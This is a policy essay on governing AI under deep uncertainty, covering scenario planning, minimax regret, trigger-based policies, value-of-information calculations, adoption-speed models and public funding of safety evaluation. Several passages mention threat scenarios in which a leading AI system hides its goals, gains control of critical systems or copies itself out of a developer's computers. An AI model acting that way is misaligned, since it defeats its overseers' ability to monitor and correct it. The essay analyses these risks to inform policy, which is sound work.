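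Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) gives the Canadian government another four scenarios, and *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, describes five more. With so many sets of scenarios, a department can easily find one that suits a policy it already favours. Testing the policy against a set written by people with different expectations would be a modest safeguard.

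### Do scenarios change decisions?

The Government Office for Science says departments have used its scenarios widely. Its worked example is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted them to test its plans for the health and care system. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It also reinterpreted the remaining uncertainties. For example, it treated global cooperation as a question of whether the UK builds or buys its AI. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists to check whether the results were credible.

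The case study describes how the department used the scenarios, but it doesn't name a policy that the department changed because of them. Officials may have changed plans without saying so publicly. Dropping both slower scenarios also weakened the test. A health service that trained fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read most scans would have too few if progress slowed, and none of the three remaining scenarios would have revealed that problem.

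Scenarios can also make decisions worse. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a paper for the US think tank Brookings, warns that people find a story more believable as it gains detail, although every added condition makes it less likely. Take-Off, for example, combines five developments: AI automates AI research, US companies merge into a partnership with their government, China nationalises its AI sector, the leading system acquires hidden goals during training, and people give it control of critical systems. If each had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have only about a one-in-three chance.

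Officials can use the UK scenarios without believing every event in them. The office expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios, and a department can test its plans against AI systems with hidden goals without assuming anything about Chinese industrial policy. But this works only if officials consider each element separately, and the format encourages them to remember the whole story.

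Montgomery and Nelson also warn that people facing a frightening scenario tend to ignore how improbable it is and concentrate on avoiding it. They cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Kanwisher argued that planning for one encouraged the military to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely. A government preoccupied with Take-Off could make a similar mistake, for example by rushing powerful AI into its own defences to keep up with a rival.

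They want governments to keep using scenarios. They praise Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which revealed that hospitals could not handle a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash. Anyone can check these findings without estimating how likely an attack is. To keep scenarios useful, they suggest a "minimal rewrite of the future" that avoids big, unsupported assumptions, such as the invention of new machine-learning methods. This advice would rule out much idle speculation, but a planner who followed it in 2020 would also have left out models that reason through a problem before answering, which developers introduced a few years later.

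### Testing policies against many futures

Robust decision making replaces a handful of stories with a large number of simulated futures. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set it out in the 2003 RAND study that also defined deep uncertainty, using economic growth and environmental damage over a century as their example. Planners have since used it mostly for water supply and flood protection. Applied to AI, it would go roughly like this:

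1. Officials list the policies they are considering and say what would count as success, for example a certain growth in productivity with no major AI-assisted attack on the power grid.
2. Analysts build a model, or several rival models, and run each policy through hundreds or thousands of futures. Every run uses a different mix of assumptions about matters such as the speed of AI progress and the strength of cyber defences.
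3. The analysts look for what the failures have in common. Light regulation might fail mainly where AI learns to automate attacks within a year and companies are slow to repair their software.
4. They revise the policy to deal with that weakness, for instance by paying for faster repairs, and run it again. Ministers then choose between the trade-offs that remain.

The analysts can leave probabilities until the end. They can discover that a policy fails when AI progress is fast without agreeing on how likely fast progress is. Then they only have to debate how likely that one condition is.

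Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends this way of thinking for AI. He argues that planners who predict first and then act tend either to disagree about the prediction and do nothing, or to agree on one and see their plan fail when the world turns out differently. He uses the idea, but not the simulations, to criticise AI companies' safety policies and to propose a registry of emergency plans. The UK's stress tests also resemble the method, but they use five futures instead of thousands and officials' judgement instead of a model.

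Robust decision making would be hard to apply in full to AI policy because it needs a model of how policies affect outcomes. Flood planners can use well-tested equations for how rainfall becomes river flow, but nobody has comparable equations for how a licensing rule affects the chance that people lose control of an AI system. When experts disagree about which of several models is right, analysts can run them all, but this can't reveal a danger that none of the models includes. For now, the method is probably more useful for narrower questions, such as how job losses would affect tax revenue, where economists have models to start from.

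### A worked example

A small example shows how such a comparison works and how much it depends on the numbers used. Suppose a government has three options. It can regulate lightly, it can require strict licences for frontier models, or it can fund research, make companies report incidents and test results, and pass emergency powers that ministers can activate later. The table gives an invented payoff for each policy in three scenarios, with the regret in brackets. Regret is the difference between a policy's payoff in a scenario and the payoff of the best policy for that scenario.

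| Policy | Slow progress | Steady growth | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light touch | 10 (0) | 20 (0) | −100 (80) | 80 |
| Strict licensing | 4 (6) | 12 (8) | −20 (0) | 8 |
| Research, reporting duties and prepared powers | 8 (2) | 18 (2) | −26 (6) | 6 |

In take-off, for instance, the best available payoff is −20, from licensing. Light touch yields −100, so its regret is 80. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the research policy, even though it is not the best choice in any of the three futures. A more cautious rule, which compares only the policies' worst payoffs, would select licensing, because −20 is better than −26.

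The government can also check how much the choice depends on probability. Call the probability of take-off *p*, and suppose that slow progress and steady growth are equally likely otherwise. The expected payoffs are then:

- light touch: 15(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 15 − 115*p*
- strict licensing: 8(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 8 − 28*p*
- research policy: 13(1 − *p*) − 26*p* = 13 − 39*p*

The research policy beats light touch when 76*p* is more than 2, which means *p* is above about 2.6%. It beats licensing when 11*p* is less than 5, which means *p* is below about 45%. Two ministers who put the probability of take-off at 5% and 40% could therefore agree on the policy without settling their disagreement about the forecast. A third who put it at 50% would prefer licensing on these numbers.

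Minimax regret does not require a forecast of *p*, but its choice can depend on a precise guess about how well the prepared emergency powers would work. If they work less well than the government hoped, and the research policy yields −40 in take-off instead of −26, its largest regret rises from 6 to 20. The largest regret for licensing stays at 8, so minimax regret now picks licensing. A research payoff of −28, only two points below the original, would be enough to make the two policies tie under this rule. Expected value is less sensitive to the change. With the payoff at −40, the research policy still has the highest expected value whenever *p* is between about 3% and 20%. At 10%, it is worth 7.7, against 5.2 for licensing.

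Minimax regret has another weakness, which decision theorists noticed in the 1950s. Adding a moratorium on new frontier models to the original table, with payoffs of −10, −10 and 0, raises the best result in take-off to 0. The largest regret is then 26 for the research policy, 20 for licensing and 30 for the moratorium. The rule's choice therefore switches from research to licensing, even though the moratorium has the largest regret of the three. Campaigners could exploit this by proposing an extreme option.

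Many people would also reject the table's assumption that licensing limits the damage in take-off. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody knows whether some policies would help or harm. They think that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make many products depend on the same model, so that one flaw could affect them all, and would draw attention away from other defences. If licensing yielded −60 in take-off, it would be worse than the research policy in every column, and so a worse choice however likely take-off was. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore disagree with supporters of licensing about what it does as well as about which future is coming, and research could help resolve that disagreement.

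The example is most useful for showing what a decision depends on. Here the government would learn that it needs to know whether the probability of take-off is closer to 1% or 10%, but would gain nothing from distinguishing 10% from 30%. It would also learn that it should test its emergency powers before relying on them.

### Signposts and changes of course

The three policies in the table stay fixed while events unfold, but a real government can change course. With adaptive pathways, officials plan for this by choosing a first step, deciding in advance what evidence would make them move to the next, and avoiding decisions that would close off later options. Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues set out a version of this approach in 2013, using Dutch water management as their example. The UK's Environment Agency ties decisions about raising or replacing flood defences on the Thames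 to how fast the sea rises.

The plan relies on signposts, which are measurable events or trends chosen in advance to show which scenario a government is moving towards. For AI, one signpost might be a trial showing that a new model helps novices make progress towards a biological weapon much more than the internet does. If that happened, the government would restrict access to such models or tighten checks on sales of synthetic DNA. Another might be a sharp rise in unemployment among office workers, in which case the government would expand income support.

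Xavier proposes a scheme for ministries, courts and regulators that is meant to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Each institution would monitor what AI can do and sort its own uses of AI by type of risk, by sector and by how easily it could reverse an error. Particular capabilities or patterns of misuse would automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. Officials would revise the rules every three or six months. Xavier says he has not tested the scheme.

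Mengesha describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use triggers that tie stricter safeguards to particular capability levels in their models. He thinks these triggers serve each company's decisions reasonably well but leave gaps between companies and between types of danger. For example, they don't specify who should do what if a model copies itself out of a company's computers but can't improve itself. Companies can also loosen their own triggers. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals let it lower its safeguards if a competitor crosses the same threshold without comparable ones.

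He proposes a registry to deal with the gaps. A public authority would maintain a library of emergencies. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger them to act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then find plans that conflict and emergencies that no plan covers. To discourage empty promises, he suggests that companies post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their trigger was met.

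Signposts are hard to set well. If a trigger is too low, officials will act on false alarms, lose credibility and come under pressure to relax the rules. If it is too high, harm will build up before they notice. Mengesha also cites experiments, based on climate negotiations, in which players had to contribute enough money as a group to avoid a catastrophe. When they weren't sure how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and wanted it to succeed.

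The problem is worse for AI than for floods because AI changes faster. Suppose a dangerous capability doubles every four months and a government needs a year to pass a law in response. The capability will grow eightfold in that time, so officials have to set the trigger at an eighth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every three months, they have to set the trigger at a sixteenth. A trigger set this low will often go off in futures where progress then stalls. If parliament has already approved the powers and ministers can bring them into force in four months, the trigger for a capability that doubles every four months can be at half the dangerous level. This is the main reason to include prepared powers in the research policy, since a government with only research and reporting could learn of the danger too late to respond.

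The government also needs a measure that remains usable as AI systems improve. METR's tests had reached their 16-hour limit by May 2026, so they could not have shown when a trigger set at 40 hours was reached. Mengesha warns that without steady funding and specialist staff, monitoring becomes occasional check-ins that provide no early warning. A government that plans this way can't wait until the policy is settled to fund evaluations, because they are part of the policy.

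### Policies that help in every future

Some measures may be worth taking whatever the signposts show. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a compromise between people who fear superintelligence and people who expect ordinary technology is unlikely to work, because steps that protect against one danger can increase the other. They look instead for no-regret policies, which help, or at least do no harm, whichever scenario comes about. They put these in three groups:

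- **Strengthening society in general.** Governments would protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building the capacity to respond.** This includes research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
- **Taking direct precautions.** They list early-warning systems, defences against known risks, help for defenders who want to adopt AI, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.

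Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, a term they take from Marchant and Stevens, who define it as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Under this approach, governments would act before anything goes wrong, but in ways that limit the damage from many kinds of shock. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this to methods that require officials to identify a risk before anyone uses the technology. They see some value in making companies pay for harm afterwards, but note that victims may struggle to prove what caused it and that the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful development.

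Calling the list "no regret" is a slight overstatement, because research and reporting cost money that a government could spend on something else. That is why the research policy in the worked example has a regret of 2 in both of the milder futures. In its first set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science used the more accurate term "low regret" to describe measures against biased AI, training in AI skills and stronger international collaboration.

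At least one item could also do harm in the worst future. Narayanan and Kapoor want to encourage defenders, such as software developers facing cyberattacks, to adopt AI. In Take-Off, the leading system is dangerous largely because people have put it in charge of critical systems while it hides its goals. A government that had spent years encouraging power grid operators and hospitals to hand their defences to the best available model would have helped to create that danger. It could reduce the danger by favouring narrower tools and independent testing, but the policy's safety would then depend on those conditions. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection fit the list better, because it is hard to think of a scenario in which knowing about failures would leave a government worse off.

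Narayanan and Kapoor identify a fourth group of measures, which would help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. These include open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, more competition between developers, and several regulators instead of one. Open Frontier notes that open release lets outside researchers examine the models, lets small firms adapt them cheaply, and makes countries less dependent on a few US companies. But it also notes that users can remove the safeguards, and that attackers generally stay ahead of defenders.

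They advise governments to pursue this fourth group cautiously and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. This is sensible for most of the group, since a government can merge regulators again or withdraw a subsidy. Open release fits badly into such a plan because a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Supporters of openness can answer that market power is also hard to undo, and that two dominant companies, as in Transformation Economy, would use their position to resist any government that tried. A government could support open release of models that independent testers have already examined, and delay it for models with untested new capabilities. This would sacrifice some competition at the frontier, but it would give the government time to learn what a model can do before its release becomes irreversible.

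## What is it worth to learn more before deciding?

Holding a model back for testing has a downside, and the tests may find nothing. Decision analysts judge whether testing is worthwhile by the value of information, which is how much better they expect a decision to turn out if the decision-maker learns something first.

Suppose a government must either allow a new kind of AI system or restrict it. In this invented example, allowing it yields 100 if the system is benign and −1,000 if it is dangerous, while restricting it yields 40 either way. With a 5% chance of danger, allowing it yields 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 on average. That is slightly more than 40, so a government that goes by averages and must decide today will allow the system.

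If the government could find out for certain which kind of system it faced, it would restrict the dangerous kind and allow the benign kind. Its average result would be 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40 = 97, so certainty is worth 97 − 45 = 52. This is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. Write *V*(*a*, *s*) for the value of action *a* when the true state of the world is *s*, and E for an average weighted by probability. Then:

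EVPI = E[max over *a* of *V*(*a*, *s*)] − max over *a* of E[*V*(*a*, *s*)]

In the first term the government learns and then chooses. In the second it chooses and then finds out.

Real studies leave some doubt, so EVPI is an upper limit on what a study is worth. In the AI example, a study that cost 60 would not be worth buying, however good it was. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) uses EVPI as the same kind of limit for medical research. It also describes a version that values settling one unknown at a time, which helps funders decide which question to study first.

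Now suppose the government can buy a test that flags 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of benign ones. The government restricts a system if the test flags it and otherwise lets it go ahead.

| System | Test result | Probability | Government's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Clean | 85.5% | Go ahead | 100 |
| Benign | Alarm | 9.5% | Restrict | 40 |
| Dangerous | Alarm | 4% | Restrict | 40 |
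| Dangerous | Clean | 1% | Go ahead | −1,000 |

The average payoff is 80.9 with the test and 45 without it, so the test is worth 35.9. Most alarms are false because benign systems are much more common than dangerous ones. But an alarm raises the chance of danger from 5% to about 30%, which is easily enough to justify restriction.

The general formula for an imperfect test with result *y* is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI:

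EVSI = E[max over *a* of E[*V*(*a*, *s*) given *y*]] − max over *a* of E[*V*(*a*, *s*)]

In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) subtracts the cost of the study from this figure to get the study's net value. Here the test is worth buying at any price below 35.9.

### When the same test is worth nothing

If the result arrives after an irreversible release, or if ministers would ignore an alarm, the test is worth nothing for that decision. If they would act on only half of the alarms, its value falls by half, to about 18.

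Ministers may also learn that today's AI designs are harmful only when they have no alternative to switch to. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that military needs shaped the choice of nuclear reactor designs, and that the industry then found it hard to move to others. By the time harm from today's AI designs becomes clear, they may be so far ahead that no safer design can compete. He suggests that governments fund alternatives early, so that they can act on what they learn.

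A test is also useless if it can't move the estimate far enough to change the decision. Going ahead is worth 100 − 1,100*p*, where *p* is the chance of danger, so restriction is better when *p* is above about 5.5%. If *p* starts at 0.01%, an alarm raises it to only 0.08%, and the government would go ahead anyway.

Some tests don't measure what the decision depends on. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) gives the example of a "shadow run", in which a company runs an AI system alongside its normal work to count the errors. A shadow run reveals nothing about how much money the system would make, so it has no value for a decision that depends on profit, though it may be worth funding to learn about risk.

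These calculations count only the value of research to the decision the analyst wrote down. Findings often matter later for choices nobody had in mind, so the method probably undervalues basic research. It works better for a specific evaluation with a known deadline and user.

### When nobody agrees on the probability

The value of the test depends heavily on the probability that experts dispute.

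| Chance of danger | Choice without the test | Value of certainty | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Go ahead | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1% | Go ahead | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| 5% | Go ahead | 52 | 35.9 |
| 10% | Restrict | 54 | 27.8 |
| 20% | Restrict | 48 | 1.6 |
| 50% | Restrict | 30 | 0 |

The test is useful only if the estimated risk before testing is between about 0.7% and 20.6%. At lower risks the government would go ahead even after an alarm, and at higher risks it would stop even after a clean result. The test is most valuable at about 5.5%, where the government would otherwise be indifferent between its two options.

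Suppose the superforecasters and AI experts from the 2022 tournament used their median extinction estimates, 0.38% and 3%, as the chance of danger here. The superforecasters would consider the test worthless, while the experts would value it at up to 19.1. This difference need not reflect their general attitudes to research, because it would reverse if the possible loss were 10,000 instead of 1,000. The superforecasters would then value the test at 24.5. The experts would restrict the system whatever the result, because the test misses one danger in five and even a negative result would leave too much risk.

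Their disagreement also affects which improvements to the test are worth funding. With the original loss of 1,000, reducing false alarms from 10% to 1% would make the test useful to anyone who puts the probability of danger between about 0.07% and 22%, which includes the superforecasters. Raising the share of dangers it catches from 80% to 99% would be of almost no use to the superforecasters, but it would make the test useful to pessimists who put the probability as high as 84%. A research programme meant to persuade both camps has to work on both kinds of error.

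Iskandar, who studies medical decisions, deals with this kind of disagreement by calculating a study's value for every probability that the evidence allows. If the evidence allows anything from 1% to 10%, the test is worth between 2.4 and 39.7. At a price of 2, it is worth buying whichever estimate is right, but at a price of 20, the decision depends on the estimate.

He also works out what information is worth to someone who has a range of probabilities instead of a single one and follows a fixed rule for deciding. One such rule is to choose the option with the best average result under the least favourable probability in the range. With a range of 1% to 10%, a government using this rule would restrict the system if it had no test, and would value the test at 27.8. If the range extended to 25%, it would restrict the system even after a clean result, so the test would be worth nothing to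 it, although perfect knowledge would still be worth 45. Very cautious governments can therefore have little use for a mediocre test.

### Steps that nobody can undo

So far we have assumed that the government decides only once. In practice it can often act, learn more and change its mind, unless the first step is irreversible.

Suppose the payoffs in the example are spread evenly over ten years, the chance of danger is 5% again, and the test takes a year. If the government can reverse its decision, it should go ahead while the test runs. It then earns an average of 4.5 in the first year and 8.09 in each of the other nine, or 77.3 in total. If going ahead is irreversible, the test is no use once the government has done so, and going ahead immediately earns 45. Restricting the system for a year and then following the test earns 4 + 9 × 8.09 = 76.8.

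A government that would otherwise go ahead should therefore wait, which loses only half a unit in the first year. Economists call the gain of 31.8 an option value, because it comes from keeping a choice open. Without a test, waiting a year and then going ahead yields 44.5, which is worse than going ahead at once, so a pause is worthwhile only if somebody uses it to learn or to make the system safer.

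Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, applies similar reasoning to companies that can deploy AI now, run a limited pilot or wait. Greater uncertainty about future AI makes waiting and piloting more valuable, because a company that has not committed can still choose not to deploy if AI disappoints. The added uncertainty doesn't change the average value of deploying now. In his model, a pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

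### Learning by waiting

Economists have built several models of how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. The models' recommendations differ largely because they are based on different assumptions about how people learn.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn as time passes. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The damage would grow with the technology's power, and some sectors that had adopted it could not switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

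The best policy in this model is to adopt the new technology slowly at first, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up later. In the model's numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. It would cause damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch away from it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

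Faster progress calls for slower adoption here because the possible damage grows faster too. A delay also sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster progress calls for faster adoption.

The 40 and 60 years come from an example and are not advice about AI. The example starts with a new technology no better than the old one, so under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula no sector should adopt the slower-growing version for about 18 years. If that version were 50% more productive from the start, about 12% of sectors should adopt it at once, and full adoption should take about 29 years. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution and say that the values of the key parameters are hugely uncertain. They also assume that people don't mind risk for its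 own sake, although the economist Charles Jones has found that attitudes to risk matter a great deal.

In the model, society learns at a fixed speed no matter how much it spends on research. The chance of disaster falls only from 20% to about 8% after twenty uneventful years. A government that could pay to learn the same thing sooner would have less reason to wait.

### Learning by using AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the only way to address some of AI's risks properly "is to ship product and learn". Gans gives this view a formal basis. He assumes that regulators discover harms only when people use AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

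Suppose the example's payoffs recur in two periods, and that full use in the first period would certainly reveal any danger. Compared with restriction, a benign system gains 60 in each period, while a dangerous one loses 1,040 in the first period and is then withdrawn by the government. If *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, going ahead is worthwhile when 120(1 − *p*) > 1,040*p*, or when *p* is below about 10.3%. Without the chance to learn, the limit was 5.5%. Someone who thinks AI is a bad bet today might therefore still deploy it to learn whether it is dangerous, provided they can withdraw it.

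If nobody can withdraw it, the advice is more mixed. Let the government choose any level of first-period use, and let the chance of discovering a danger equal that level. At a 5% chance of danger, a government that can't learn would deploy fully, but one that can learn should start at about 55%. At 6%, the government that can't learn would not deploy at all, while the one that can should start at about 45%. At 7%, neither should deploy. (Some formulas in Gans's January 2024 manuscript contain algebra slips, so these figures come directly from the payoffs in his model.)

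*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a smaller step called beta testing. A developer releases a system to a limited number of users, and the regulator then approves it for everyone or withdraws it. The paper cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, as a real case.

In the later version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the regulator, which can't observe what the developers believe. Taxes and liability then work badly, because a developer who is sure that its system is harmless doesn't expect to pay for any damage. The regulator does better by directly setting the size of the trial and making wider release depend on the results. The 2023 version concluded that mandatory testing or approval was not enough, and recommended combining testing with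 liability. Because the economists' advice changed with their model, a government should be slow to base policy on either version.

Their case for small trials depends on how much a trial can reveal with few users. They use a formula in which the chance of learning something rises steeply with the first few users and then levels off. A trial with 1% of the users needed for certainty might have a 10% or a 63% chance of revealing the risks, depending on how steep the curve is. Nobody knows which figure is closer for AI, and the answer probably varies by harm. For example, a trial with 1,000 users might reveal bad medical advice but is unlikely to reveal an effect on elections.

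Guerreiro and colleagues see no role for a trial if release is irreversible. In their model, the regulator should allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. They reach this result by giving the second period no weight, so nothing learned in the first can matter. That assumption fits a release that settles everything at once, but not a case where a company can test a model on its own servers before publishing it for anyone to download.

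### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting and learning by use. In its model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. Both time and larger scale reveal more about the dangers. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but is more eager to expand, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains.

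They derive an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the amount it would choose itself, given what it knows, and revises it as new evidence arrives. The company pays no tax below the cap and may always scale up more slowly.

This policy gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows and however eager it is. If the company stops short of the cap, it has probably seen something worrying. Because the company is less cautious than society, a risk that worries it should worry society too, so its restraint helps both. This is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway through. The earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) derives a similar adaptive quota for the case where learning comes only from use.

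Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say how high the cap should be, who should set it or how anyone would enforce it. Their regulator also needs a reasonable idea of the danger to work out how far it would go. If it knows very little, the cap may be badly wrong, even though no other policy could guarantee a better result with the same knowledge. Public research could therefore improve the cap without changing the rule.

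They also think, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful models was premature, because later models did not cause significant harm and taught people a great deal. What people learned from those models is a fair argument for learning by use, but the absence of harm is weaker evidence that the call for a pause was premature. In the worked example, a government that skips the test and goes ahead avoids harm 95% of the time, and the test would still have been worth buying.

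### Can research replace waiting and use?

Research is a third way to learn. It can produce an answer sooner than waiting would, without necessarily exposing the public to the danger. Gans calls learning that doesn't require adoption "lab learning" and thinks making it more accurate would be a promising use of policy because it may be the cheapest method.

Lab research works, he says, when what researchers study behaves the same way outside the lab. Regulators already rely on this for drugs and building materials. Many questions about AI models seem to be of this kind, such as whether a model can find flaws in software or help novices with a harmless task that stands in for making a pathogen. Researchers can answer these questions before release, so Altman's claim about the "only way" is too strong.

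Studying a harm before deciding works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists the costs of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as effects that are hard to assess without real deployment. Gans notes that AI may weaken students' motivation by making their work harder to assess, but may also, over a longer period, give them new, personalised ways to learn. A short study could find the first effect but miss the second, and so delay something useful. A trial in twenty schools would help, but it couldn't show how employers will treat qualifications once every student has the same tools.

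Deploying AI teaches people little about its dangers unless somebody monitors the results. It took an evaluation to show how badly Epic's sepsis tool worked in hospitals. Gans's model assumes that full use is certain to reveal any danger. If full use revealed only half of dangers, the highest chance of danger at which it makes sense to deploy in order to learn would fall from 10.3% to about 7.1%. Incident reporting and independent monitoring therefore strengthen the case for deploying AI to learn from its use, so people who want faster adoption have their own reason to pay for them.

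The hardest risks appear only in use and cannot be undone. Loss of control over a very capable system could be one of them. Deploying such a system to learn about the risk is unacceptable, and waiting teaches little if nobody is running it. Research is the remaining option, but a laboratory may not reproduce the conditions that matter. If the test in the example caught only 30% of dangers, with the same rate of false alarms, its value would fall from 35.9 to 9.9. If it caught 10%, it would be worthless, because an alarm would be just as likely for a benign system as for a dangerous one. Anyone who relies on a clean result therefore needs evidence of how often the test misses dangers.

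Research can also make a system safer, a benefit that these calculations leave out. If an alignment method reduced the chance of danger from 5% to 3.5%, going ahead would be worth 61.5 instead of 45, even with no test to tell dangerous systems from benign ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their speed limit still works when safety research or new institutions can turn a dangerous technology into a safe one over time. They assume that making the technology safe gets harder, or at least no easier, as it grows. Under that assumption, a government has another reason to slow down during the research.

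## Why should the public pay for this research and not the AI companies?

AI companies already do much of the research on AI risk and could afford to do more. Supporters of public funding reply that companies will fund too little of it on their own, and that outsiders need findings that don't come from the companies selling the product.

### What a company gains from knowing

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and its producer can't easily keep anyone from using it. A published method for detecting hidden goals in an AI model comes close to being one. Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962 argued that companies underinvest in basic research because a company pays the full cost of work that also benefits its rivals.

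Companies could get round this by pooling their money, but they would still have little reason to count harm to outsiders. Suppose a study that would help prevent a certain kind of accident is worth £3 million to each of five developers and £100 million to everyone else. If it costs £2 million, any one of the developers would pay for it. If it costs £10 million, none would pay alone, but they could split the bill because it is worth £15 million to them together. If it costs £40 million, the five would turn it down even together, although it is worth £115 million to society as a whole. Liability law narrows this gap, but a company can't pay out more than it owns.

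The gap can also make a test worth less to a company than to a government. The invented test in the earlier example was worth 35.9 to a government facing a 5% chance of danger and a loss of 1,000. A company with the same payoffs, but bearing only a tenth of the loss, would ignore an alarm from that test. After an alarm, the chance of danger is about 30%, and going ahead would still earn the company 40.7 on average, against 40 for holding back. The company therefore has no reason to buy the test. In a race, it would be even less willing to hold back, because a rival could take its customers.

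Companies have good reasons to fund some of this research. A model that ignores instructions is a bad product, so developers will pay to make models obedient. They have much less reason to study rare disasters, job losses or harm to people who aren't their customers. They will probably also underfund the science of testing, because better methods would help every developer and regulator, not only the company that paid for them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from tests about how a model behaves outside the settings tested.

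### What safety work costs a developer

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) works out what a developer would give up by doing more safety research. The model covers the 18 months between AI that can replace a company's programmers and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At first, 50% of the computing power goes to research on making AI more capable, 45% to serving customers and 5% to safety research.

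A company that gives more computing power to safety has to take it from capability research or from customers. Halving the share for capability research would delay the end of the period by about four months, and the company could lose its lead. Taking computing power from customers causes no delay but gives them a worse service. If the company raises the safety share to just under 15% this way, customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth. If the company also does more of the safety work early, the same reduction in service cuts the probability of losing control of AI from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower.

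Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so these figures show what that group's judgements imply, not how large the real danger is. The developer in the model also has no interests of its own and does what a regulator decides. A real company might refuse the same bargain, because it and its customers would bear the cost while everyone shared the benefit. Gan reports that safety used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of 2026. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues had called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

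Extra spending brings diminishing returns, though. In the model, doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, partly because Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power. Developers do some of that learning by studying models that customers already use, which outsiders can't do without access.

### Grading one's own model

A developer that assesses its own model has a financial interest in the result. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of model use, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic may still have been right about the risk, but METR found gaps that Anthropic's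 own staff had let through.

METR did this unpaid. It accepts no compensation for such work, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Evaluators can therefore be independent of developers without public money, but someone else has to fund them. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says that the evaluators still lack a viable business model. Donors can support a few small nonprofits, but it is less clear that they would pay for routine testing of a whole industry.

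Evidence from another industry suggests that who pays auditors affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, that assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors passed far fewer factories that should have failed, and the factories cut their pollution. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, which creates the same conflict of interest, although alignment is much harder to measure than pollution.

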